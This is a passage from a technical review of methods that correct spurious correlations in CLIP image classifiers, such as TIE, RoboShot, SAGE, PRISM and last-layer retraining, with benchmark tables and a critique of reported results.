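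D(z) = (1/k) · Σ [dist(z) / dist(z_o)]

The sum runs over the k reference images z_o closest to z, and dist is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. D is about 1 if z is as close to the reference images as they are to one another, and larger if z lies outside the group.

In an invented example, a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.25 with "landbird in land" and 0.24 with "waterbird in land", and D is 1.10 for the first group and 1.02 for the second. With λ = 10, the scores become 0.096 and 0.197, so the waterbird group scores higher. The full method also gives each class an average score that includes its similarity to the plain class prompt, and it picks the class with the highest group or average score.

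Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use λ = 10 on Waterbirds, which gives the reference images far more weight than the text. If two prompts have similarities of 0.27 and 0.24, a difference of about 1.2% in D is enough to offset the first prompt's higher similarity. At this setting, the method behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier built from labelled photographs. It uses 56 reference images per group, or 224 in total for Waterbirds, with known classes and backgrounds. A second version infers the backgrounds but still needs the class labels. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call both versions zero-shot because neither trains any weights, but RoboShot and TIE work without class labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the same 224 images would be a useful comparison.

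The theoretical argument for D is that it restores information about how common each kind of embedding is, which cosine similarity ignores. The argument assumes that log D rises in proportion to the negative log of the group's density, up to a bounded error. But D is a ratio of distances, so it is close to 1 wherever an image and its neighbours are equally spread out, in dense and sparse regions alike. The assumption may therefore fail in the sparse regions that contain the rare images.

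### Choosing the prompt for each image

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt and leaves the image embedding as it is. It starts with 80 templates, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For each image, it gives every template a separation score, which is the image's highest similarity to any class prompt minus its lowest, and classifies the image with the highest-scoring template. The method requires only the class names, so the spurious feature doesn't have to be identified.

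The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over five models: ALIGN, AltCLIP and three from the CLIP family. Ye and colleagues ran TIE with inferred backgrounds.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | RoboShot | TIE, inferred background | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.7% | 41.5% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| CelebA | 75.3% | 79.5% | 69.8% | 80.6% |
| PACS | 75.5% | 78.0% | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| VLCS | 23.0% | 30.1% | 31.7% | 33.8% |

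On Waterbirds, choosing one of the 80 templates at random gave 40.1%, and averaging all 80 gave 36.2%. Selecting by separation adds about five points over a random choice. But with CLIP's ResNet-50, SAGE gave 41.3%, lower than the 45.8% from a random template.

It is unclear why a large separation should indicate a good prompt, since a misleading background can also produce one. Suppose one template gives a waterbird on land similarities of 0.27 with "landbird" and 0.24 with "waterbird", while another gives 0.25 and 0.26. SAGE picks the first template, which misclassifies the bird. Ye and colleagues' theory is inconsistent on this point. The spurious class scores clearly higher than the true one in their theorem, but the two are nearly tied in their argument for the separation score. The better support is empirical, since templates with higher average separation on CelebA also had higher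 worst-group accuracy for all five models.

### What the text-guided methods must be told

These methods use different amounts of information, which matters when comparing their results.

| Method | Source of the spurious attribute's name | Images needed in advance | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | language model | none | none |
| TIE | user | a batch, to estimate λ | background of every image classified |
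| TIE, inferred background | user | a batch, to estimate λ | none |
| Density-aware translation | user | reference images | class and background of the references |
| Density-aware translation, inferred background | user | reference images | class of the references |
| SAGE | not needed | none | none |

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare most of these methods on the same model, CLIP's ViT-L/14.

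| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.7% | 31.9% | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| RoboShot | 64.4% | 45.2% | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| TIE, inferred background | 79.0% | 61.6% | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| TIE | 84.1% | 78.8% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Density-aware translation, inferred background | 87.9% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 84.9% |
| Density-aware translation | 89.6% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 84.9% |

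(On CelebA, the "background" is the person's gender.)

Every method raises worst-group accuracy on both datasets. On Waterbirds, RoboShot gains 13 points in the worst group but loses 19 on average, because it misclassifies many more birds in the other groups. TIE's worst-group accuracy is 17 points lower when the background is inferred than when it is labelled. Lu and colleagues closed most of a similar gap for a ViT-B/32 by training a small network on 1,000 images with labelled backgrounds and using its predictions instead.

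The figures for RoboShot and TIE match those in Lu and colleagues' paper, so the table does not replicate them independently. But some numbers changed in copying. For RoboShot with CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues report 26.61% worst-group accuracy and 69.06% average accuracy, while Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 69.60% and 96.05%.

Papers that ran the methods themselves report very different results. The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for ViT-L/14 models.

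| Method | Lu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Yeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 31.9% | 27.6% | 44.5% |
| RoboShot | 45.2% | 48.1% | 70.5% |
| TIE, inferred background | 61.6% | 39.1% | – |

RoboShot's result varies by 25 points between papers and TIE's by 22, more than many of the differences between methods within one paper. The teams may have used different pretrained weights, and the wording of the prompts also has a large effect. Lu and colleagues tested different background prompts for the version of TIE that infers backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 65.3% with specific places such as "sea" and "farmland" after "a photo with", and 45.9% with only the words "fluid" and "ground". A user without labelled test images would have no direct way to tell which wording works best.

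TIE's results also depend on the type of image encoder. With CLIP's ResNet-50 and inferred backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was slightly below that of zero-shot classification (34.1% against 35.4%). Lu and colleagues suggest that the text direction and the corresponding image direction match less well in that model.

### Satellite images and X-rays

Waterbirds has only two classes, and most of the difficulty comes from the background. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of 62 kinds of place, such as airports and swimming pools, divided into five groups by world region. The results are again for the ViT-L/14.

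| Method | Average | Worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 26.0% | 18.1% |
| RoboShot | 19.8% | 10.9% |
| TIE | 26.6% | 20.2% |
| Density-aware translation, inferred region | 29.6% | 18.6% |
| Density-aware translation | 31.2% | 27.8% |

CLIP's low overall accuracy is a bigger problem than the gap between regions. It classifies only about a quarter of all the images correctly, so even if TIE brought every region to that average, nearly three in four answers would still be wrong. RoboShot makes the results worse. Density-aware translation gains almost ten points in the worst region, but it uses 50 reference images for each group. If each combination of class and region counts as a group, as the formula implies, that is up to 15,500 labelled images.

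Both papers also report large gains in detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, using a CLIP model trained on biomedical images, with gender as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 44.8% for zero-shot classification, 52.2% with TIE and 65.2% with density-aware translation. Density-aware translation reached 72.4% when gender was inferred instead of taken from the labels, which is surprising if the method works because of those labels. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 23 or 29 images (12 of 23 is 52.2% and 21 of 29 is 72.4%). A single X-ray would then change the result by three or four points, so the ranking of the methods is very uncertain.

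### Attention heads

One can also look inside the image encoder for the parts that respond to the background. In a vision transformer, each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different patches of the image and add it to a running total. The final embedding is a sum of such contributions, so one can calculate how much each head adds to a class's score. For head h with contribution c_h, the head's effect on the choice between class y and the alternative y′ is

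V_h = c_h·t_y − c_h·t_y′

where t_y and t_y′ are the class text embeddings. Yeo and colleagues use this in a method called Locate-Then-Correct. For each image, they record the head with the largest effect. They do this only for birds on the "wrong" background and compare the images that CLIP misclassifies with those it gets right. Heads that come out on top more often in the errors count as spurious, and those that come out on top more often in the correct answers count as class heads. The idea is that when CLIP mislabels a waterbird on land, the background has probably outweighed the bird.

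Yeo and colleagues correct the model by replacing the output of each spurious head with its average over the dataset, so that the output no longer depends on the image. They also amplify the class heads, using RoboShot's formula for helpful features. Choosing the heads requires validation images labeled by class and background, although they report that about 20% of these labels were enough.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 73.3% for a ViT-B/16 and from 44.5% to 74.6% for a ViT-L/14. RoboShot reached 70.5% with the ViT-L/14 without labels. With backgrounds predicted by CLIP, Locate-Then-Correct reached 75.5% with the ViT-L/14 but only 61.8% with the ViT-B/16.

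Amplifying the class heads helped much more than silencing the spurious ones, so the gains come largely from strengthening the evidence about the bird and only partly from making the model less sensitive to the background.

Yeo and colleagues then reused the set of spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds to test the models on CounterAnimal's hard photographs. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 55.2% for the ViT-B/16, from 66.1% to 66.3% for the ViT-L/14, and from 72.7% to 73.8% for a ViT-H/14. These gains were at most 1.1 points, compared with up to 30 on Waterbirds. RoboShot lowered accuracy slightly for all three models. CounterAnimal's backgrounds are more varied, so the heads that respond to water and land may be the wrong ones to silence.

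Gender heads transferred better, possibly because gender has the same two values in every dataset, whereas "background" covers many different things. Yeo and colleagues selected the heads using 25 occupations and tested them on 152 others. For the ViT-B/16, the gap for the ten most affected of these other occupations fell from 74.0 to 10.0 points. Correcting the same heads also reduced gender imbalance when the model searched a separate set of face photographs for words such as "evil".

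The selected heads also don't all have the same function. In the ViT-L/14, the head that Yeo and colleagues identified as spurious seems to encode the association between birds and backgrounds. Silencing it barely affected the model's ability to recognise the background, while silencing a different head sharply reduced that ability. If this holds more widely, silencing the right head could weaken a misleading association without removing the model's information about backgrounds, which a projection along a background direction can't do.

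### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the encoder's internal activations x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) nⱼ

Here nⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, fⱼ(x) is how strongly its feature is active, and b is a constant. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on the 768-dimensional activations of each layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32.

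To decide which features to remove, they split the training images by whether the spurious attribute is present. They then zero every feature whose average activation is at least a threshold τ higher when the attribute is present. They choose τ based on average and worst-group accuracy on validation images, so the method needs labels for both class and attribute.

On Waterbirds, the best result raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%. On CelebA, Joseph and colleagues reversed the usual task by having the model recognise gender, with blond hair as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. These percentages fit a group of 180 people, which would make the gain six more correct answers. This gain is also the best from twelve layers, with the best autoencoder chosen for each, so chance could account for much of it.

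The gains were larger when Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points. Worst-group accuracy then reached 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is still well below the 61.2% that Lu and colleagues report for TIE with inferred backgrounds on a ViT-B/32, although the prompts and starting accuracies differ.

The same method did much better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else. Setting about 1% of the features to zero raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one set of attacked pictures and from 66% to 72% on another, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points. Written words may be easier to remove than backgrounds because they have little to do with how the object looks. To find these features, Joseph and colleagues compared each ImageNet photograph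 with a copy that had a word added, much like GRIT's pairs. For Waterbirds, they compared whole sets of images, which can differ in the birds as well as the backgrounds.

### Concept decomposition

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, look for meaningful directions in the final embeddings without using a second network. They first take the singular value decomposition of a matrix A of normalised image embeddings, A ≈ UDVᵀ, which finds perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation. These directions may not have a clear meaning. For example, if half the pictures show only a boat and half only a dog, and both kinds vary equally, the decomposition may return "boat plus dog" and "boat minus dog" rather than a direction for each.

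Zhao and colleagues therefore rotate the directions with Varimax, which chooses the rotation R that makes the entries of UDR as uneven as possible, so that each image has large values for a few concepts and near-zero values for the rest. In the example, this separates the boat from the dog. The columns of VR are the concept directions. One can name a concept by looking at the images with the highest values for it, or automatically by finding the text descriptions whose embeddings match it best.

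Once the concepts are named, a user can find the ones that describe backgrounds and delete them. Because the concepts' directions are perpendicular, deleting one is a projection like those above, but the direction comes from images rather than a text prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that removing background concepts increased worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a standard dataset with spurious backgrounds.

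Varimax provably recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and signs, if the concepts vary independently across images and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Spurious correlations violate the independence condition. If most of the waterbirds in the data are on water, "waterbird" and "water" do not vary independently, and Varimax may return a mixture of the two. Deleting that mixture would also remove some of the information about the bird. The problem should be smaller if the concepts come from a broad collection of images in which birds and backgrounds vary more freely.

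### Projection onto the class texts

SubTTA, a method from 2026, specifies what to keep in the image embeddings, so the spurious attribute doesn't have to be named. At test time, it projects the image embeddings onto the span of the class text embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted sums. For bird photographs, this removes any direction unrelated to either "waterbird" or "landbird".

This projection cannot change a zero-shot prediction by itself. If P is the projection and t_c the text embedding of class c, then t_c already lies in the span, so

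(Pz)·t_c = z·(P t_c) = z·t_c

The projection leaves every class's score unchanged, and rescaling the projected embedding to length one would not change the predicted class either. The projection can therefore help only in combination with another step. The "TTA" in the method's name stands for test-time adaptation, which means adjusting the classifier to unlabelled test images. That adjustment may work better when the distances between images no longer reflect irrelevant details.

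The projection removes less as the number of classes grows. Two class texts span only two of the 512 dimensions, but ImageNet's 1,000 class texts may span all of them, and then a plain projection removes nothing. The projection also keeps any spurious feature that the class texts contain. In the cow-and-camel example, the two texts lie on a single line that combines the animal with the ground. The cow on sand projects to (−0.17, −0.22), and the classifier still labels it "camel".

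## Tests in which post-hoc corrections fail

Researchers have mostly tested text-guided corrections on Waterbirds and CelebA, where one attribute misleads the classifier and its name is easy to guess. In a 2026 preprint, Mertia and colleagues tested several of these corrections on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object can both mislead the classifier.

### Corrections on UrbanCars

Mertia and colleagues corrected the image embeddings of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and trained a linear classifier on them. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the uncorrected embeddings, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.71%. After correction, it was 11.29% with PRISM-mini, 8.06% with RoboShot and 3.23% with PRISM. (PRISM-mini is a simpler version of PRISM that computes its projection from the attributes' text embeddings instead of learning it.)

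One reason is that all three methods rely on a language model to name the misleading attributes. The language model is given only the class names, from which it can infer that country cars usually appear in the countryside. The names give much less indication of the second object, which the designers of UrbanCars pasted in. Mertia and colleagues therefore wrote prompts for PRISM and PRISM-mini that name both attributes correctly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 17.74% and 20.97%, still far below that of the uncorrected classifier.

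The preprint gives two figures for the uncorrected classifier's overall accuracy, 81.18% in the main text and 83.87% in the supplement. Both places give its worst-group accuracy as 38.71%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with the corrected classifiers. The 83.87% figure is probably right, because the main text puts the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy at 45.16 points, which is 83.87 − 38.71. The researchers may have copied 81.18% from the wrong row, since it is also the worst-group result of their own method.

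The percentages fit a test set with 62 images in each of the eight groups, so we can work out roughly where the errors are. For images with a misleading background, half of which also have a misleading object, the uncorrected classifier's lowest accuracy was 68.55%, or 85 of 124. It got 24 of 62 right when both attributes were misleading, so it must have got 61 of 62 right when only the background was misleading. This calculation, which the table repeats for each method, assumes that a method's lowest accuracies all belong to the same type of car.

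| Correction before training | Overall | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 98% | 92% | 39% |
| RoboShot | 72.4% | 89% | 95% | 8% |
| PRISM | 61.5% | 61% | 63% | 3% |
| PRISM, true attributes | 67.9% | 81% | 73% | 18% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8% | 94% | 92% | 11% |
| PRISM-mini, true attributes | 76.6% | 92% | 94% | 21% |

The uncorrected classifier does well when only one attribute is misleading, probably because the other attribute then points to the right answer and roughly cancels it. When both are misleading, the evidence about the car usually doesn't outweigh them. PRISM-mini barely changes accuracy in the easier cases but lowers it sharply in the hardest one, while PRISM lowers it in all three. With 62 images, an accuracy of 39% has a standard error of about six points, so the drop to 3% is clear and the drop to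 21% is somewhat less certain.

Corrections can also fail when there is only one misleading attribute. Mertia and colleagues ran the same comparison on Waterbirds, BAR and BFFHQ. BAR contains pictures of six actions, mostly in their typical places. BFFHQ contains faces to classify by age, with a misleading demographic attribute. In the versions used here, 1% of BAR's training images and 0.5% of BFFHQ's break the usual pattern. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the trained classifiers.

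| Correction before training | Waterbirds | BAR | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| RoboShot | 63.6% | 54.9% | 56.0% |
| PRISM | 64.8% | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| PRISM-mini | 70.6% | 57.8% | 57.2% |

PRISM helps on BAR and BFFHQ, but all three methods make the trained classifier worse on Waterbirds. All three improved zero-shot classification on that dataset, with PRISM raising worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 67.9%. Unlike the zero-shot rule, a trained classifier can partly undo a correction. If a projection shrinks the background signal and its noise to a tenth of their size, the classifier can rely on the background as much as before by making the weight on that signal ten times larger.

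### Overlap between the two attributes

Mertia and colleagues suggest that the corrections fail on UrbanCars because the text directions for the two attributes overlap. The directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58 after the part that both share with the class is removed. Removing one direction therefore leaves part of the other, and the classifier can switch to what remains.

Removing one of two unit vectors with cosine 0.58 leaves the other with a length of

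√(1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.81

When a method removes only the first attribute's direction, about 81% of the second direction remains. All of it would remain if the two directions were at right angles, so the loss comes from their overlap. Removing both directions together eliminates both, whatever the angle between them.

If a method removed overlapping directions one after the other, the second removal could reintroduce a component along the first direction. For example, if the object direction is (1, 0), the background direction is (0.58, 0.81) and the image embedding is (1, 1), removing the object direction gives (0, 1). Removing the background direction next gives about (−0.47, 0.34), which again has a component along the object direction. RoboShot avoids this by first making its directions perpendicular, and PRISM-mini uses an orthogonal projection, which can remove both directions at once.

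The failure with the true attributes must therefore have another cause. The text directions may be inexact, so removing them leaves much of the difference between a city and a field in the image embeddings. Or they may contain information about the car, which the projection then deletes. The second problem probably affects PRISM, since its accuracy fell even where the two attributes roughly cancel. PRISM-mini's results fit either explanation. Training a classifier on corrected embeddings, with equal numbers of images from all eight groups, could help distinguish the two. If it recognised the cars as well as a classifier trained the same way on uncorrected embeddings, the projection would not have deleted much useful information.

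### A linear map learned from confusable images

Mertia and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no attribute names. It finds pairs of images from different classes with very similar embeddings, such as a sedan and a pickup both on a city street. Of the 16.0 million cross-class pairs in the training data, 18.1% shared the background, the object or both. Of the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% did, and nearly half shared both.

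The method learns a matrix W that replaces each embedding x with Wx, rescaled to length one. With s as the cosine similarity of a pair after this change, it minimises

average of max(0, s − m₁) over similar cross-class pairs + average of max(0, m₂ − s) over dissimilar same-class pairs

The first term pushes the sedan and the pickup apart until their similarity falls to m₁. They share scenery, so W can separate them mainly by amplifying the differences between the vehicles. The second term pulls together dissimilar images of the same class until their similarity reaches m₂. A linear classifier trained on the result reached 81.18% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, averaged over three runs, and 90.59% overall. By the same calculation as before, its accuracy fell to about 89% when only the background was misleading and 86% when only the object was. It did slightly worse than the uncorrected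 classifier in these cases and much better when both were misleading.

Unlike RoboShot and PRISM, the method needs class labels for the training images. It also needs some images that break the usual pattern, such as pickups in city streets, because otherwise it has no such pairs to push apart. Mertia and colleagues compared it with other post-hoc corrections and an ordinary linear classifier. A more informative comparison would be a linear classifier that gives extra weight to the training images it gets wrong, since that classifier uses the same labels.

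They also applied W to the images and classified them with text prompts. The main text reports 81.18% worst-group accuracy for this version too, with a standard deviation of 2.28 points, but the supplement reports 66.13% for a single run. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The results with a linear classifier are more consistent. The supplement's single run gave 83.87%, which differs from the main text's result by about two images.

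The benefit also depends on the encoder. In single runs, the map raised worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 87.10% for SigLIP and from 80.65% to 83.87% for DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images. DINOv3 without correction was almost as good as the corrected CLIP model.

### Prompt wording and choice of model

Before any correction, the zero-shot classifier in these experiments had 0% accuracy in the worst group of UrbanCars and 50.0% overall, the same as guessing. Sarridis and colleagues found that one SigLIP model reached 86.4% in the worst group without any correction. The two studies used different models and prompts.

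Sarridis and colleagues use prompts that name types of car, such as "sedan", while Mertia and colleagues' prompts for PRISM call the classes "urban car" and "country car". If Mertia and colleagues' zero-shot classifier uses the same class names, a pickup on a city street matches "urban" because of the street.

With the prompts based on car types, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 51.2% and its ViT-B/32 scored 29.6%. The average over the models trained on OpenAI's data was 48.7%. If the ViT-L/14 also scored about 49% with these prompts, the wording would account for roughly 49 of the 86 points and the model for the rest. The estimate is rough, since the scores of the OpenAI models have a standard deviation of 15.6 points and model size does not predict accuracy on this test.

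Mertia and colleagues' results for Sparse Embedding Modulation (SEM), another 2026 correction, support the same conclusion. SEM leaves the image embeddings unchanged and removes from the class text embeddings the components that respond to many unrelated captions. It raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 0% to 61.29%. Changing only the text embeddings can therefore recover at least 61 of the 86 points on that model, so the difference between models accounts for at most 25. Together, the two estimates suggest that the text embeddings account for between half and three quarters of the gap.

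Neither estimate is exact, partly because the studies may have used different test images. The percentages in Sarridis and colleagues' study are consistent with groups of 125 images, about twice the size of those in the preprint. Still, a classifier with better class descriptions would have been a stronger baseline for the zero-shot corrections than one that scores 0%.

### Attribute information left in the embedding

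Removing one direction or a few numbers from an embedding does not completely remove an attribute. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the attribute remains afterwards, using face photographs labelled by race, gender and age, and 512-dimensional embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/32. (They are a different team from the Zhao and Li who worked on concept decomposition.)

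An earlier method, SFID, finds the 100 coordinates that best predict an attribute and replaces them with neutral average values. This changes nearly a fifth of the embedding, but linear probes can still predict each attribute almost as well as before, because the other 412 coordinates contain nearly the same information. Gender accuracy, for example, fell only from 94.7% to 94.0%.

Zhao and colleagues instead remove directions, which can combine many coordinates. They train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, project out the directions it uses, and repeat on what remains. The table gives the accuracy of a new probe for the attribute they tried to remove.

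| Attribute | Original | 100 coordinates replaced | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (7 groups) | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Gender (2 groups) | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| Age (9 groups) | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Removing one direction hardly matters, even for an attribute with only two values. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two coordinates average +1 for women and −1 for men, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear classifier gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second and is right 86.8% of the time. If we remove its direction, (4, 1), the remaining direction still predicts gender with 64.5% accuracy. Removing the direction between the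 two averages, (1, 1), would leave no information about gender. So a direction that predicts an attribute well isn't necessarily the best one to remove.

The last five of the ten age directions also contain a lot of gender information. Removing the first five left gender prediction accuracy at 94.0%, but removing all ten reduced it to 55.5%, which is lower than the 59.3% left after removing ten gender directions. Age accuracy barely changed between five and ten directions, possibly because a probe can get about 30% right by always guessing the most common age group.

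Removing most of the attribute information may not change predictions much. Zhao and colleagues also removed five directions before using the ViT-B/32 to recognise 52 occupations. They measured how much more often the model predicted each occupation for one gender than for the other. The average difference fell from 11.6 to 9.9 points, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. Some of the remaining difference may be correct, because the photographs may not show men and women equally often in every occupation.

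### Closing the gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in largely separate regions. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving the two sets closer together can reduce accuracy.

The simplest correction computes the vector g from the average text embedding to the average image embedding. It then subtracts αg from every image embedding and adds αg to every text embedding, where α sets the strength. The score of image x for class c becomes

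(x − αg)·(t_c + αg) = x·t_c + αx·g − αg·t_c − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, only the third term affects the comparison between classes, because the second and fourth are the same for every class. The correction therefore gives each class a fixed bonus of −αg·t_c. If −g·t_c is 0.30 for "cow" and 0.34 for "camel" (invented values) and α = 0.5, the bonuses are 0.15 and 0.17. For a photograph with similarities of 0.25 to "cow" and 0.24 to "camel", the correction changes the label from "cow" to "camel". The formula is only approximate for the experiments, which rescale the corrected embeddings to length one.

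Sato and colleagues tested the correction on ten datasets and found that a mild correction could help. With the best setting for each dataset, it fixed 3,487 wrong predictions and made 1,556 correct ones wrong. With the worst setting, it fixed 5,238 wrong predictions but made 33,804 correct ones wrong. On average, five classes received two thirds of each dataset's new errors. The predictions had concentrated on a few labels, a problem known as hubness.

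The classes with the largest bonuses tended to gain the most predictions. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonuses, predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered in most cases. This is good evidence that the bonuses cause much of the damage from this simple shift. Closing the gap isn't always harmful, however, since CLIPRefine, which trains the encoders further, narrowed it while maintaining or improving accuracy. Less accurate versions of CLIPRefine also tended to have more concentrated predictions, but this is only a correlation.

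TIE also gives each class a fixed bonus for a given image background. With many classes, this could concentrate predictions on a few labels. Comparing the counts of predicted labels before and after a correction would reveal this without labelled test images, although a change in the counts can also be an improvement if the original predictions were unbalanced.

### Fruit in unusual colours

Naming visual features in the prompts doesn't always make a classifier more robust either. For *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. They combined 37 names with nine colours to make phrases such as "purple lemon", downloaded 20 images for each phrase, and removed the irrelevant ones by hand.

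CLIP's ResNet-50 classified 81.02% of the ordinary test photographs correctly but only 51.25% of the collected images. It often chose a class that matched the object's colour, such as "lemon" for a yellow eggplant. Gare and colleagues added visual attributes to the prompts, selecting them by comparing a large pool of words with images. The new prompts raised accuracy to 85.63% on the ordinary photographs and 55.09% on the collected images, but the gap between the two grew slightly, from 29.8 to 30.5 percentage points.

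Colour explains at most part of the drop, because the images also include sketches and drawings. Even so, replacing "yellow" with "purple" in the description of an unusual lemon gave only small gains. A linear probe trained on fruit in many colours would show whether the embeddings still contain enough information about shape.

Gare and colleagues also show why a language model can be a poor source of visual features. The model describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless drawings. Using descriptions from a language model, the ResNet-50 reached 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet when the prompts also contained the class names, and 15.5% when they didn't.

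Unlabelled images from the new environment can be a better guide. Gare and colleagues looked for words that matched ImageNet-Sketch images more closely than they matched ordinary ImageNet photographs, such as "colorless" and "cartoon", and added the top five to the prompts. With these words, accuracy on the sketches was 35.3%, compared with 33.3% for "a photo of a" and 31.6% for the bare class name. This method can identify a style change that affects the whole collection, but it wouldn't find the background problem in Waterbirds unless the mix of backgrounds also changed.

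### Types of failure

The failures have at least five different causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribute | A language model overlooks the second object in UrbanCars | Name the true attribute and see whether accuracy rises |
| Several attributes | GRIT removes the background, and the classifier relies more on the object | Test images in which only one attribute is misleading, for each attribute |
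| Overlap with class information | Ten age directions also contain most of the information about gender | Train on balanced groups with and without the correction, and compare accuracy |
| Information left behind | A new probe predicts gender with 92.9% accuracy after one direction is gone | Train a new probe for the attribute on the corrected embeddings |
| Feature absent from the embedding | CLIP may represent a doodled dog and a doodled cat in the same way | Train a probe on many labelled images from the test environment |

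The checks require labels that users of zero-shot classifiers often don't have. Training on balanced groups requires the most labels, because it needs labelled examples of the rare combinations.

A correction can fail for several reasons at once. On UrbanCars, naming the true attributes helped PRISM, so the wrong attributes were part of the problem. The remaining loss could come from deleted class information, leftover attribute information or both. A method should remove more directions if background information remains, but fewer if it has deleted information about the car. Closing the gap between images and texts also does harm through overlap, because the shift changes the ranking only if g has different components along different class texts.

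A failed probe is good evidence that a feature is absent from the embedding only if the probe had enough training images. Even then, a nonlinear classifier might find information that a linear one misses. Nobody has reported such a test for the unusually coloured fruit, so it is unclear whether CLIP's image encoder loses the shape of a yellow eggplant or its text embeddings give too much weight to the colour.

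## Comparisons with retraining on labelled data

On UrbanCars, an ordinary linear probe did better on the worst group than the same probe trained on embeddings corrected by any of three text-guided methods. Someone with labelled images might therefore get better results by retraining the last layer or the whole encoder than by correcting the embeddings.

### Retraining the last layer

A network may recognise birds well and still make mistakes because its last layer gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images, 95% of which showed the bird on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when the birds appeared on plain grey. When every training image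 showed the bird on its usual background, the accuracies were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the others had learned almost as much about birds.

Deep feature reweighting keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with a new one, trained by logistic regression on held-out images with equal numbers from every group. In the earlier two-feature example, this is like training with b = 0. The ground no longer predicts the label, so the best classifier ignores it.

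Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. GroupDRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

These results are for an ImageNet network, but the method also works on CLIP. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) reported that a CLIP vision transformer with ordinary training had worst-group accuracies of 57.9% on Waterbirds and 23.3% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups gave 89.7% and 85.6%.

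Last-layer retraining can use only the features the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gave a shape bias of 81.4%.

Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated why. In their experiments with image and text classifiers, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when both sets had the same group balance. Better balance in the held-out set explained most of the gains. Two methods that don't need group labels for retraining balanced the groups indirectly. One of them gives more weight to images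 that the original network gets wrong, which often come from the rare groups.

### Feature distortion

Retraining the whole encoder can improve its features, but it can also make them worse under shift. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on ten shifts, using CLIP and other pretrained models.

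| Method | Average accuracy, reference sets | Average accuracy, shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

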